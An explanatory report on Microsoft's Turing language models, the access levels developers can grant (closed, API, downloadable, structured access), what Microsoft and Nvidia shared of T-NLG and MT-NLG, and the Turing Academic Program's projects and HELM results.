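# Access to Microsoft's Turing language models and the Turing Academic Program

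## The Turing models and the kinds of access a developer can give

Microsoft Turing is a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text how to produce, complete or classify text. Microsoft built them mainly for its own products. Two of them, Turing-NLG in 2020 and Megatron-Turing NLG in 2021, were the largest models of their kind when Microsoft announced them. Some outside researchers got to use them, but Microsoft did not publish their weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run, study and alter the model without its developer.

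This kind of access falls somewhere between secrecy and open release. Several researchers have tried to classify the options in between, but their classifications differ, partly because the researchers use the same words for different things.

### Project Turing and its models

Project Turing is the Microsoft group that made the models. It dates from 2017, according to the Business Insider report behind Slashdot's *Microsoft's Project Turing is Building AI to Rival Google and Open AI*, and its work went into Bing, Office and Xbox. Saurabh Tiwary, the vice president in charge, told Microsoft's venture fund M12 that the group's two jobs were to build language models for Microsoft's products and to open those models to developers and academics outside the company (*Direct Line with Saurabh Tiwary*, 2022).

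Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, or T-NLG, in February 2020. NLG stands for natural language generation, and the model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. It has 78 layers and 17 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights. In its announcement, *Turing-NLG*, Microsoft called it "the largest model ever published", but the company had published only a blog post with benchmark scores and sample outputs, including an opening summary written by T-NLG. A small number of academics could also try a private demo.

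Megatron-Turing NLG, or MT-NLG, followed on 11 October 2021. Microsoft made it with the chip maker Nvidia, and at 530 billion parameters it was about three times the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Microsoft presented it as the successor to T-NLG and the largest "monolithic" model of its type. The word "monolithic" excludes sparse models, which use only part of their network on any one input. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in a technical paper of nearly the same title, acknowledged that other groups had already trained sparse models with more parameters in total. Microsoft sometimes calls MT-NLG T-NLGv2, Nvidia calls it Megatron 530B, and Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) list it as TNLG v2 in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*.

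Turing Natural Language Representation, or TNLR, is a family of Turing models that do not generate text. They turn a passage into a point in a mathematical space where passages of similar meaning lie close together. Tiwary gave the example of sentiment analysis, in which software can guess the mood of a new sentence by comparing its position with those of a few labelled sentences. Microsoft's *Introducing the next wave of AI at Scale innovations in Bing* described how Bing used both kinds of model by September 2020. T-NLG completed half-typed queries, and models built on TNLR helped to rank results and answer questions. In the same post, Microsoft invited businesses to sign up for a preview of TNLR but not of T-NLG. Anyone who reports having had "access to Turing" may therefore mean access to a model that cannot generate text.

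### What there is to release

A developer can publish some parts of a language-model project and withhold others. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts these parts into three overlapping groups: the model itself, components that help outsiders analyse its risks (training data, evaluation results), and components that help them replicate it (a technical paper, training code, settings).

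A paper can describe a model to outsiders, but it doesn't let them query the model. Smith and colleagues reported MT-NLG's layer count, learning rate and batch size, and the share of each of 15 datasets in its training mix. A laboratory with enough money could use these details to attempt a similar model.

Training code goes further, since it solves the problem of splitting one model across hundreds of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Nvidia published its Megatron-LM code. Nvidia's *Scaling Language Model Training to a Trillion Parameters Using Megatron* reports timings for a 530-billion-parameter configuration with the same number and width of layers as MT-NLG. Those runs lasted a few hundred steps, enough to measure speed but far too few to produce a useful model.

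An untrained model is the architecture with its starting weights, and the starting weights are random. Smith and colleagues drew MT-NLG's from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.004. The recipient still has all the training to do, and Nvidia offers a rule of thumb for how long that takes:

training time in seconds ≈ 8 × T × P ÷ (N × X)

Here T is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, P the number of parameters, N the number of GPUs and X the operations per second that each GPU achieves. MT-NLG trained on 270 billion tokens. For its 530-billion-parameter configuration, Nvidia measured 163 trillion operations per second on each of 2,520 GPUs. At that speed, the formula gives about 32 days to turn the untrained model into MT-NLG, assuming nothing goes wrong.

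Outsiders with access to a model's training data can check it for bias and for test questions. MT-NLG's developers named their sources, eleven of them from a public collection called The Pile, and explained how they filtered and de-duplicated the text. These details help, but outsiders need the filtered text itself to check whether it includes a particular test question.

A developer can give access to a model's outputs in two ways. It can publish samples it has chosen, though Solaiman warns that these can be cherry-picked. It can also let outsiders send their own inputs and read the replies. This lets them test the model, but only its behaviour, and only while the developer keeps the service running.

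Access to the trained weights permits nearly everything else: running the model in private, fine-tuning it (continuing its training on new material), examining its internals, and removing its safety features. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the developer also supplies what an outsider needs to use the weights: the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model. An open-weight model need not be open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves its "fully open" category for models that also come with data and code, without restrictions on use.

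### Levels of access, and the gate

From systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022, Solaiman derives six levels of access.

| Level | What outsiders get | Solaiman's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher, Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over a period | OpenAI's GPT-2, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion |
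| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Requests sent from the outsider's own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, with some other component held back | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component | EleutherAI's GPT-J, BigScience's BLOOM |

(An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which one program sends requests to another.)

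Developers separately decide who can use a system, which Solaiman calls gating. They can gate a hosted model, an API or a download, but a fully open system is ungated by definition. Gating works better when the developer keeps the model, because it can revoke a user's access. With a download, an approved user can pass the files on. A plan to start with hosted access can still fail, as it did when Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after its hosted release.

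The second level, staged release, doesn't fit well in the table because it is a schedule, and at each point on the schedule the model is at one of the other levels. Solaiman partly concedes this by noting that GPT-2 might count as downloadable today.

GPT-2 is the precedent for what Microsoft did with T-NLG. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest, while its staff and outside partners studied the possible harms. OpenAI believed that the smaller versions would be less useful for misuse such as writing convincing fake news. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, objects that the smaller versions were worse at everything, which makes limiting size a very blunt way to control use. The staged release did at least end with the largest model publicly available.

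Microsoft began with limited access, as OpenAI had with GPT-2, but did not go on to release the weights. It first offered T-NLG as a demo to a few academics, and on the page of its later academic program it described "a stepwise approach to releasing the technology". The T-NLG announcement does not discuss OpenAI's release policy, so I infer OpenAI's influence from the timing and form of Microsoft's release. T-NLG also fits a wider pattern. Solaiman found that closed and limited releases became more common after GPT-2, particularly for models from large companies, while models under six billion parameters mostly remained relatively open.

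### Open, limited, closed

Liang and colleagues used a simpler classification in HELM, a study in which a Stanford team ran the same tests on 30 language models. They called a model open if anyone could download its full weights, limited if it was available through an API, and closed if it was neither but its owner had given the team access for the research. MT-NLG was closed in this sense, and the team sent it 590,756 queries. The study left out models that the team could not access at all, such as Gopher.

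Other researchers use the word differently. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) applies it to every model whose weights are not externally available, including the OpenAI models that Liang and colleagues had labelled limited. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) lists MT-NLG with Gopher among models that only their developers could use. That paper's list describes the position in September 2022, although the paper appeared two months after HELM. The mistake probably arose because there is little public record of private access until the researchers who received it publish.

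### Structured access

Shevlane's idea of structured access does not correspond to a single category in these schemes, because it concerns the purpose of an arrangement as well as its form. Structured access is a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system, which the developer designs to prevent harmful use and to stop the user from bypassing the restrictions by modifying or copying the system. It therefore needs use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which keep the user from building a version without the use controls.

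The idea is that a model is both information, a file that people can copy and inspect, and a tool that does work. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information, much as a keycard opens only certain rooms of a building. Shevlane's cautionary example comes from Microsoft, where researchers worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT and published the model without the last piece of code needed to make it produce text. Users who found substitute code online had the full chatbot and the others could not generate text at all, so withholding some of the information did nothing to separate good uses from bad ones.

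For the same reason, Shevlane does not count GPT-2's staged release as structured access. GPT-3 does qualify, because OpenAI vetted users, set rules for applications, and could watch for violations and revoke access. Structured access can also go beyond questions and answers. Shevlane suggests that a developer could let approved researchers fine-tune a model or run tests on its internals without giving them the model file.

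Controlled access is the broader term for any arrangement in which the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model and how, whatever the developer's motive.

### Three awkward cases

Microsoft wrote in 2020 that it was "releasing a private demo" of T-NLG. The chosen academics could use three functions: free-form generation, question answering and summarization. This is gated, hosted access on Solaiman's gradient. The model is still closed by HELM's definitions, and a team outside the chosen group could not have evaluated it. It is less clear whether the demo was structured access. The mechanism fits, but Shevlane's definition includes preventing misuse, and Microsoft gave the demo's purpose as testing and feedback.

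An API open only to approved applicants, as GPT-3's was at first and as Nvidia's early-access service for MT-NLG would later be, looks easier to classify. Solaiman would call it gated API access, and Liang and colleagues would call it limited. The developer has released the service but not the weights. Such an API can still be hard to distinguish from a private loan, because the line between limited and closed access seems to depend on whether strangers have a standing offer to apply, regardless of how many are accepted. An owner that rejects nearly every applicant would therefore count as offering limited access, even though in practice it is lending the model privately.

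The untrained model is the most misleading of the three. VentureBeat's *Nvidia makes massive language model available to enterprises* (2021) reported an offer that, in Nvidia's words, included "scripts, code, and 530B untrained model". A customer who accepted would get MT-NLG's design but not its trained weights. The offer doesn't fit at a single point on Solaiman's gradient, because the components for replication are available while the trained model remains closed. HELM's test is whether a model has downloadable weights or an API. By that test the offer changes nothing, which is the right answer for anyone who hoped to study MT-NLG. The design is useful for testing hardware. Microsoft's *Azure scales 530B parameter GPT-3 model with NVIDIA NeMo Megatron* describes a 530-billion-parameter benchmark on 175 virtual machines that got a training step down to 55.7 seconds.

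The claim that a developer "released" a model therefore means very little unless the reader knows which component the developer shared, through what channel, and with whom.

### Access beyond release

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) have since argued, in *Beyond Release*, that even those three answers leave something out. They distinguish release, which is whether a component is available, from access, which is whether a particular person has what it takes to use it. They divide access along three axes: resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces and the skill a user needs), and utility (whether the system suits the user's purpose, for instance by handling the right language).

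Their clearest example is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. Running it locally at its original precision takes at least 810 gigabytes of memory and 11 Nvidia H100 GPUs, which cost about $300,000 upfront, not including the servers. Through an API, the same model cost $5 per million input tokens. A student with a small budget could therefore do more with a closed model through a cheap API than with open weights and no hardware, even though a ranking by openness alone would place the open-weight model higher.

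MT-NLG would have needed even more memory. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 1.06 terabytes, which would fill 14 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, not counting working memory. Training takes far more, because the computer must also store the corrections to each weight and a running record of past corrections. Smith and colleagues estimate that this takes 20 bytes per parameter, or over 10 terabytes in total. Fine-tuning every weight by the same method would need as much.

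Academics could have done some work with the weights. The 2025 scheme keeps the 2023 gradient's question of whether the developer releases a model and adds the question of whether outsiders have the hardware to run it. Outsiders can rent or share hardware, or compress a model to fit what they have, but only the developer can decide to publish the weights. For HELM, Liang and colleagues ran BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on sets of eight A100 GPUs, using a system that pooled computers from several institutions.

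## What Microsoft and Nvidia shared and what they withheld

### T-NLG: a demo and a training library

In February 2020, Microsoft announced a private demo of T-NLG, limited to "a small set of users within the academic community". The same day, it open-sourced DeepSpeed, the library it had used to train the model.

T-NLG was too big for any single GPU. With Nvidia's Megatron-LM code alone, the developers would have had to split each copy of the model into 16 pieces and use 1,024 GPUs. With the DeepSpeed library, they needed four pieces and 256 GPUs, and Microsoft reported that this cut training time by a factor of three. Nvidia listed the hardware as 16 of its DGX-2 servers in *Microsoft Trains Turing-NLG*.

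A laboratory with similar machines could have trained something much like T-NLG. Microsoft published the model's dimensions, learning schedule and training length. The model trained for 300,000 steps of 512 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, or about 157 billion tokens in total. Microsoft described the training data only as "the same type of data" used for Nvidia's Megatron-LM models.

The Register's *Meet Clippy 9000* complained that T-NLG's benchmark scores were difficult to verify, because Microsoft had withheld the model and had not explained how it tested it. This is a little harsh, since Microsoft named its public benchmarks and pointed out that OpenAI had raised its own score on one of them with extra filtering that T-NLG did not use. But part of the evidence came from human annotators who compared T-NLG's answers with those of an older Microsoft system, and nobody outside Microsoft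 could rerun that comparison. Even the academics with the demo probably could not have checked the score on WikiText-103, a standard test of word prediction, because computing it requires the probability that the model assigned to each word, and the demo's three functions all produce finished text.

The Register also asked whether a paper would follow. A Microsoft spokesperson replied that "no additional papers" were expected, and had no details to share about future plans.

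### MT-NLG: a detailed recipe

Microsoft and Nvidia disclosed much more about MT-NLG, first in the October 2021 announcement and then in the January 2022 technical paper. The model has 105 layers, each 20,480 numbers wide, with 128 attention heads (components that relate the words of a passage to one another).

Smith and colleagues also explained how they fitted the model onto the hardware. They split each layer among the eight GPUs of one server, where communication is fastest. Each of 35 servers held three successive layers and passed its results to the next, like an assembly line, so one copy of the model filled 280 GPUs. To speed up training, they ran up to 12 copies side by side on different text and combined what the copies had learned after each step.

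An outsider can use these details to check the companies' account of the training. Each full-sized step covered 1,920 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so 270 billion tokens take roughly 69,000 steps. The paper gives step times between 44.4 and 60.1 seconds, depending on the number of servers, so the training would take 35 to 48 days. Kari Briski, an Nvidia vice president, told VentureBeat that training had taken six weeks.

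The developers were also fairly open about test contamination, which occurs when a model's training text contains the test questions. They searched about 320 million documents for passages that matched their benchmarks and cut out each match along with 200 characters on either side. This split 35,988 documents and removed 1,109 entirely.

MT-NLG's lead over GPT-3 varied widely between benchmarks. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, MT-NLG scored 87.2% and GPT-3 scored 86.4% when given a few solved examples in the prompt. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts, MT-NLG scored 78.2% and GPT-3 scored 60.5% without examples. On RACE-h, a reading test from English examinations, MT-NLG scored only about 48%, while a system trained specially for the task scored 91.4%.

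The developers used a public testing program, the lm-evaluation-harness, with some changes, so this time outsiders knew roughly how the testing worked. But they still could not repeat it, or investigate why the model's score on a test called HANS fell. HANS tests whether a model uses grammar or just relies on the words two sentences share, and guessing scores 50%. Microsoft reported in October 2021 that MT-NLG scored 60.7% on it without examples, but the January paper gives 51.6%. A change in the wording of the questions might account for the drop, and anyone able to query the model could have tested that explanation.

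The sample outputs need similar caution. The researchers used MT-NLG to help write their paper's abstract, but they generated several candidates for each sentence, picked one and edited it where necessary.

### The developers' own bias tests

Smith and colleagues had trained MT-NLG without any countermeasures against social bias, and they expected to find some.

The researchers first tested MT-NLG for gender bias about occupations. For each of 323 occupations, they gave the model the prompt "The (occupation) was a" and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. The male words were more probable for 78% of the occupations. The researchers also subtracted the logarithm of the male probability from that of the female probability and averaged the differences across all occupations, with zero meaning no overall lean. The average was −0.77. If these are natural logarithms,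 the male words were typically a little over twice as probable as the female ones. OpenAI had reported 83% and −1.11 for GPT-3, but it used different occupations and a different template, so the comparison supports only the conclusion that MT-NLG was about as biased as its peers.

The researchers next had the model continue prompts such as "The woman was regarded as" 800 times each, and listed the 100 most common adjectives for each group in the first sentences of the continuations. Almost 80 of the 100 were the same for men and women, though "beautiful", which ranked second for women, was among the words that distinguished their list. The results for ethnicity were much worse. The adjectives that distinguished the list for Black people included "lazy", "immoral" and "stupid", while those for White people included "virtuous" and "civilized".

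A sentiment test produced a similar result. The researchers scored the generated words with SentiWordNet, a dictionary that rates words as positive or negative, and found considerably more negative words in the text about Black people than in the text about Asian or White people. They called the ethnicity results "clearly unacceptable for deployment".

Smith and colleagues acknowledged that word counts are a crude measure because they ignore context. "Racist" was one of the distinctive adjectives for White people, but a count cannot show whether the generated text called them racist or denied that they were. The tests also covered only two genders and three ethnic groups, and another test on six religions used just three templates. Still, the differences between ethnic groups were large and appeared with two methods, so they are hard to attribute to the method.

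The developers concluded that MT-NLG should not go into production without countermeasures. The October announcement had already required "proper measures" to limit harm to users for any production use. The developers hoped their work would help other researchers devise such measures, and listed five kinds: filtering the training data, altering it, rewording prompts, fine-tuning the model, and steering its outputs.

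It isn't clear how other researchers were supposed to try these methods on MT-NLG. The first two require retraining the model, and fine-tuning requires either the weights or a service that fine-tunes the model for the user. Researchers who could only query the model could reword prompts and perhaps filter the replies, while those who had only the paper could not try any of the methods.

### Nvidia's offers

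Under Nvidia's copy of the October announcement, one commenter asked how an end user could get access to the model and whether Microsoft's Azure cloud would provide it. Neither company replied. In a forum thread titled *MT-NLG*, another person asked whether the trained model would appear in NGC, Nvidia's software catalogue. This person received replies pointing to the support page of an unrelated product and then back to the announcement.

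Nvidia made its first offer in November 2021, when it announced that enterprises could use its NeMo framework, a set of tools for training language models, to "customize LLMs, such as the Megatron 530B". Briski's email to VentureBeat made clear that the Megatron 530B on offer was untrained. The announcement was easy to misread because people normally customize a model that has already been trained. The press release that AIwire (2021) carried invited organizations to apply for early access to the framework.

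Customers also had to supply the hardware. Nvidia recommended its SuperPOD systems, which VentureBeat reported cost $7 million to $60 million each, or $90,000 a month by subscription. A DGX A100 server started at $199,000. At that price, the 560 servers in the supercomputer that trained MT-NLG would have cost about $111 million. Briski suggested that customers could start with smaller models.

Nvidia later took applications for access to the trained MT-NLG through a managed API, though the evidence for this is second-hand. SourceForge's listing for *Megatron Turing* has what looks like Nvidia's own text, announcing "an Early Access program for its managed API service" to speed up research and let customers experiment, and Slashdot's listing has a paraphrase. Neither listing is dated, so the managed API may have been a separate service or an early form of the one Nvidia announced next.

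That was the NeMo LLM Service, which Nvidia announced on 20 September 2022 in a press release carried by TMCnet (2022). According to insideHPC's *NVIDIA Launches Large Language Model Cloud Services*, early access would start the following month and developers could already apply. Nvidia's *New on NGC* lists MT-NLG among the service's models, alongside smaller ones of 3, 5 and 20 billion parameters.

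Approved users could do two main things with MT-NLG. They could prompt it, either through the API or in a "playground" that required no programming. They could also adapt it to a task by prompt learning, for which Nvidia used a technique called p-tuning. P-tuning searches for a short series of artificial tokens that make the model do the task better when added to the user's text. These tokens are lists of numbers that need not match any word. The search takes a few hundred examples and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Its calculations run through the whole model, and Nvidia's machines did them in minutes to hours. The customer got a set of prompt tokens that was useful only with the model it had been made for.

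One sentence in the announcement leaves it unclear whether customers could get MT-NLG's weights. Nvidia wrote that tuned models could run "on cloud instances, on-premises systems or through an API". Taken literally, that includes MT-NLG, and a customer who ran it on its own premises would have had a copy of the weights in some form. But the announcement specifically offers MT-NLG only through the cloud API, so Nvidia may have been referring to the smaller models.

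Nvidia chose who could use the service, although Paresh Kharya, an Nvidia director, told VentureBeat in *Nvidia enables broader usage of AI with LLM cloud services* that it "enables everyone to access and experiment" with large language models. According to the *NeMo Microservices* page, which dates from a later stage of the program, Nvidia asked applicants to join its developer program, describe their use case and apply from an organization's email address. Nvidia declined applications from personal accounts, and successful applicants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers without an institution therefore could not get access, and those with one would have needed to check whether the agreement allowed publication.

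By March 2023 Nvidia had more than 60 customers in the early-access program. It named the financial research firm Morningstar, the writing-software company Writer, and WASP, a Swedish research program that was generating synthetic data for fine-tuning. It did not say which of them, if any, used the largest model.

Nvidia had by then renamed the service NeMo, and in a press release that month it offered models of 8 to 530 billion parameters, "regularly updated with additional training data". SoftwareOne's *NVIDIA NeMo*, a marketplace listing, calls the largest one GPT-530. GPT-530 was presumably MT-NLG or a descendant of it. If Nvidia updated it, a researcher who queried it in 2023 may not have been testing the model described in the 2022 paper.

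The service was still in early access in September 2023, when AIwire's *Nvidia Releasing Open-Source Optimized Tensor RT-LLM Runtime* (2023) quoted an Nvidia manager as saying that the company would offer its foundation-model services "a little later this year". The service ended on 5 February 2025, according to the *Release Notes* of another Nvidia product, from which Nvidia removed support for the service. After that date, customers could no longer use any prompt tokens they had made for MT-NLG unless they had another way to run the model.

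### Why the companies kept the weights

Neither company appears to have given a public reason for withholding the weights of either model. Microsoft said the T-NLG demo was for "initial testing and feedback", which explains why it showed the model to some academics but not why it excluded everyone else. The October 2021 announcement of MT-NLG does not mention releasing the weights, and the developers' warnings about bias concern production use. ZDNet's *Nvidia Clarifies Megatron-Turing Scale Claim* described MT-NLG as a research project rather than a commercial product, but research projects often publish their weights. The "stepwise approach" on Microsoft's academic program page is more a description of a policy than a reason for it.

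Any explanation is therefore an inference, and the most obvious one is commercial. It fits T-NLG best. When Microsoft announced the model, it anticipated writing assistance in Office and answers to users' questions about their own documents. It also argued that training one large central model and sharing its abilities across many tasks was more efficient than training a new model for each. Bing was using T-NLG by September 2020. A company that plans to build features for several products on one model has good reason not to give that model to competitors. DeepSpeed helped competitors too, but they still had to pay for their own training.

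Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 may have influenced its decision to keep MT-NLG private. By the time MT-NLG was ready, Microsoft had a large language model to sell to its cloud customers, and a free model three times the size could have competed with it. The licence cannot explain the earlier decision to keep T-NLG private, because Microsoft announced the licence in September 2020, seven months after that decision.

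The untrained model suited Nvidia's main business of selling hardware very well, since every customer who trained it would need many GPUs. In a similar case, Nvidia published speed figures for a trillion-parameter model that it never finished training. Kharya frankly compared these figures to a car's "miles per gallon" in comments to ZDNet, since customers could use them to estimate how much computing they would have to pay for. Microsoft likewise used a 530-billion-parameter benchmark to advertise Azure.

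But hardware sales are a weaker explanation for withholding the trained weights, because running MT-NLG also took expensive hardware. Nvidia's figure of half a second per response was for two DGX systems, which cost about $400,000. Publishing the weights might well have sold more GPUs. Nvidia also didn't object to publishing weights in general, since its catalogue already offered dozens of pretrained models. MT-NLG differed from most of these in its cost, which VentureBeat put in the millions of dollars, and in having a second owner. Nvidia may have been willing to release it and Microsoft unwilling, but there is no direct evidence that they disagreed.

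The companies may also have worried about harm, given the results of the bias tests. Nvidia nevertheless offered MT-NLG to customers eight months after the paper came out, and its announcement mentioned no countermeasures, although Nvidia could revoke a customer's access to the API.

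## The Turing Academic Program: terms, participants and results

Microsoft set up the Microsoft Turing Academic Program (MS-TAP) in early 2021, about eighteen months before Nvidia announced its language-model service. The program gave selected university teams what Microsoft called a "private preview" of Turing models. Stanford's HELM got its access to MT-NLG through the program.

### Aims and terms

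Microsoft's stated reason for the program was safety. It acknowledged that large language models could produce biased and toxic text, and said it wanted to understand their benefits and drawbacks before any general release. Under its "stepwise approach", a few academics would start with TNLR, and later phases would add larger models "upon successful completion" of the first phase. Microsoft seems to have expected a wider release eventually, because it wrote that the research would show how the models were likely to perform "when released more broadly". It did not define success or say what findings would justify moving from one phase to the next.

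A second reason was the universities' limited resources. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Tiwary wrote in *Tapping into Large Language Models with Microsoft’s Turing Academic Program* that experiments with the largest models took more data and computing power than most university teams had. This shortage was a reason to help as many people as possible, but fear of harm was a reason to admit few. Microsoft admitted few teams and gave each of them a good deal of help.

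MS-TAP's three goals were for researchers to study how the models behaved on a variety of tasks, identify unintended outcomes and judge their severity, and develop ways to reduce the harm.

Each project began with a proposal. Microsoft published a summary of it, with the names of the academics and the Microsoft employees who would work with them. Microsoft named four to seven employees for each Phase 1 project, and four employees, including Tiwary, were on all five. Teams could run their experiments on Microsoft's Azure cloud. By Phase 2, the program offered MT-NLG, the fifth version of TNLR, and a 2.5-billion-parameter model that handled both images and text. Laboratories that wanted to join a later phase could get in touch by email.

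Microsoft does not appear to have published the rest of the terms. It described the participants as "leading academics and researchers" but gave no selection criteria and did not say how many teams it had turned down. It also did not say whether it reviewed papers before publication, how long access lasted, how much computing power each team received, or whether a team could hold a model's weights.

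Whether Microsoft could review papers before publication matters most for interpreting the results. If it could block a paper, the absence of a damaging finding about a Turing model would mean little. HELM shows that Microsoft allowed the publication of at least some unflattering results, but this could have been its general policy or a term that Stanford negotiated.

### The projects

Phase 1 had five projects at six universities and centred on TNLR. Phase 2 had nine projects at seven institutions.

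| Phase | Institution | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | UC Berkeley and UC San Francisco | Extracting data from medical notes |
| 1 | Brown | Effects of biased wording in prompts |
| 1 | EPFL (Lausanne) | Making models less reliant on misleading correlations |
| 1 | Georgia Tech | Measuring and reducing social bias |
| 1 | University of Washington | Toxicity, factual accuracy and memory |
| 2 | Carnegie Mellon | Dialogue |
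| 2 | Carnegie Mellon | Teaching robots by language and demonstration |
| 2 | EPFL | Methods of choosing a model's next word |
| 2 | Harvard | Health records |
| 2 | Harvard | Reasoning |
| 2 | MIT | Faster training and fine-tuning |
| 2 | Mila (Quebec) | Machine-written summaries |
| 2 | University of Michigan | Interpreting TNLR models |
| 2 | Stanford | A broad benchmark for language models |

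Some of these plans required more than entering prompts in a text box. In Microsoft's published Phase 2 summaries, one Carnegie Mellon team proposed to fine-tune a Turing text generator to follow a diagram of a conversation, and the MIT team proposed to fine-tune large models with limited memory. Microsoft would have had to either give the academics access to the weights or have its own staff do the fine-tuning.

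In October 2022 Microsoft held an online workshop where teams from EPFL, Stanford, Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Michigan reported on their work. The agenda also included how to make Microsoft's models "more accessible to academics" (Microsoft, 2022), which suggests that the company did not think MS-TAP had fully solved the problem of access.

### Phase 1: two papers about public models

Horvitz and Tiwary chose two papers as highlights of Phase 1. Neither tested a Turing model.

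In the first paper, *Was it “said” or was it “claimed”?* (2021), Patel and Pavlick of Brown University studied whether small signs of a writer's opinion affect the text a model produces. They took 11,735 pairs of Wikipedia sentences, each pair made up of a sentence before and after editors replaced slanted wording with more neutral wording. They had each model continue both versions and compared the results.

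The slanted prompts led to more emotional text. With GPT-3, a sentiment classifier rated 46% of sentences as negative after slanted prompts, compared with 30% after neutral ones. The share of positive sentences also rose, from 16% to 23%. The effect appeared even in the smallest model tested, with 124 million parameters, and did not clearly grow with model size. A test for rude or sensitive content found no significant difference.

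The researchers used four public versions of GPT-2 and also GPT-3, which they got access to only after the conference had accepted their paper. They credited MS-TAP with supporting the work and thanked Microsoft employees for advice and help with computing. They may have chosen these models because the Brown project needed models that generate text, while Phase 1 offered TNLR.

The EPFL paper, *Invariant Language Modeling* (Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, 2021), had six Microsoft employees among its nine authors. It aimed to stop models from learning correlations that hold in some kinds of text but not in others. For example, a model may prefer "he" in a sentence about a doctor because its training text mentioned more male doctors.

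The method divides the training text into "environments", such as news and encyclopedia articles, and gives each its own output layer on top of a shared model. Predictions always average the scores from all the layers, but training updates the layers in turn, each on text from its own environment. The model should therefore rely more on correlations that help in every environment than on those that help in only one.

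In one experiment, the researchers swapped the gendered words in part of a dataset. Ordinary training removed the gender bias only when the altered and unaltered parts were about equal in size. The new method did about as well when the altered part was a tenth the size of the unaltered part, which would save developers much of the work of preparing balanced data.

Peyrard and colleagues ran their main experiments on two small public models, distilBERT and RoBERTa, and a further one on a multilingual version of RoBERTa. They warned that much larger models might behave differently. Small models are reasonable for developing a method because retraining them many times takes little compute. But the original proposal was about "massive language models", and the paper does not establish whether the method works on them.

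Both papers are useful research, and MS-TAP supported both. They are weak evidence that private access to Turing models is valuable, because another group could have run nearly all the same experiments without that access.

### HELM's tests of MT-NLG

HELM, from Phase 2, is much better evidence. Liang and colleagues tested 30 models, of which 10 were open, 17 limited-access and 3 closed. The closed models were MT-NLG, a smaller Turing model with 6.7 billion parameters, and one from Anthropic.

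The researchers gave every model the same prompts, usually with five solved examples, on 16 core tests. MT-NLG's providers covered the cost of the team's 590,756 queries to it. A similar number of queries to GPT-3 came to $8,440 at OpenAI's prices. Some of the tests required the probabilities that a model assigned to words, which the 2020 demo of T-NLG had apparently not supplied. The team published all the prompts and raw replies, including MT-NLG's.

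The researchers ranked the models by comparing them in pairs on each test and counting how often each model won. MT-NLG had the second-highest win rate for accuracy, behind OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which won more than 90% of its comparisons. Anthropic's model, which came third, had 52 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as MT-NLG. Unlike MT-NLG, the OpenAI and Anthropic models had been trained to follow instructions. Liang and colleagues concluded that this training was a more efficient way to improve accuracy than making a model bigger.

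Model size seemed to help with factual knowledge. MT-NLG and Anthropic's model had similar scores on most tests, but MT-NLG was clearly better at answering questions without a reference text. It scored 38.5% to Anthropic's 28.7% on one such test, and 34.3% to 22.3% on another.

MT-NLG also came second in fairness. HELM's fairness score measures how accurate a model remains after changes to the text, such as rewriting it in another dialect, so an accurate model tends to score well even if it repeats stereotypes.

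A separate test, BBQ, checks directly for stereotyping with multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Some of the questions are ambiguous because the text does not give enough information to choose an answer. MT-NLG was the third most accurate model on BBQ, at 44.9%. It and the two more accurate models were the only ones whose errors on the ambiguous questions tended to match prejudices in society. This is consistent with the developers' own bias tests and is a good reason not to cite the fairness ranking alone.

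MT-NLG's worst result was on robustness. It scored 72.6% on NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, and ranked third. When the researchers introduced small changes such as typing errors and counted the model's worst result across the altered versions, its score fell to 38.9%. A company that had seen only the first score might have put MT-NLG into a product whose users often make typing errors.

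Christian Cosgrove and Vishrav Chaudhary, who co-wrote HELM, were among the Microsoft collaborators named on the Stanford proposal, so HELM was not a fully independent test of MT-NLG. The shared prompts and published replies limited the room for favouritism, and the NarrativeQA result was not favourable to Microsoft. However, outsiders cannot repeat the queries to check that the model would give the same replies. The researchers noted that the owner of a private model might update it during the study, and they had to assume that this had not happened.

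### The gap between open and non-open models

HELM's private access also let Liang and colleagues compare models by how available they were. They found that the best non-open model beat the best open one on all 16 core tests. On six of the nine question-answering tests, no open model was among the top three, which were generally text-davinci-002, Anthropic's model and MT-NLG.

The best open model was usually within five percentage points of the best non-open one. The gap was larger on several tests of knowledge and on two tests that required ranking passages by how well they answered a search query.

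Access does not itself affect a model's accuracy. Training may explain the gap between open models and the rest, because no open model in the study had received much training on human preferences, which seems to have helped the two leading instruction-trained models. Size may also explain it, at least for MT-NLG, which had about three times as many parameters as the largest open model. Secrecy was not the cause, since limited models generally did best, followed by closed and then open ones. This ranking arose mostly because text-davinci-002 happened to be available through an API.

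The researchers described the gap as a snapshot of 2022. Open models such as OPT-175B and BLOOM had narrowed it considerably in the preceding year. But the true gap may have been wider than the one measured, because the researchers could not test some private models that they expected to be very accurate, such as Google's PaLM.

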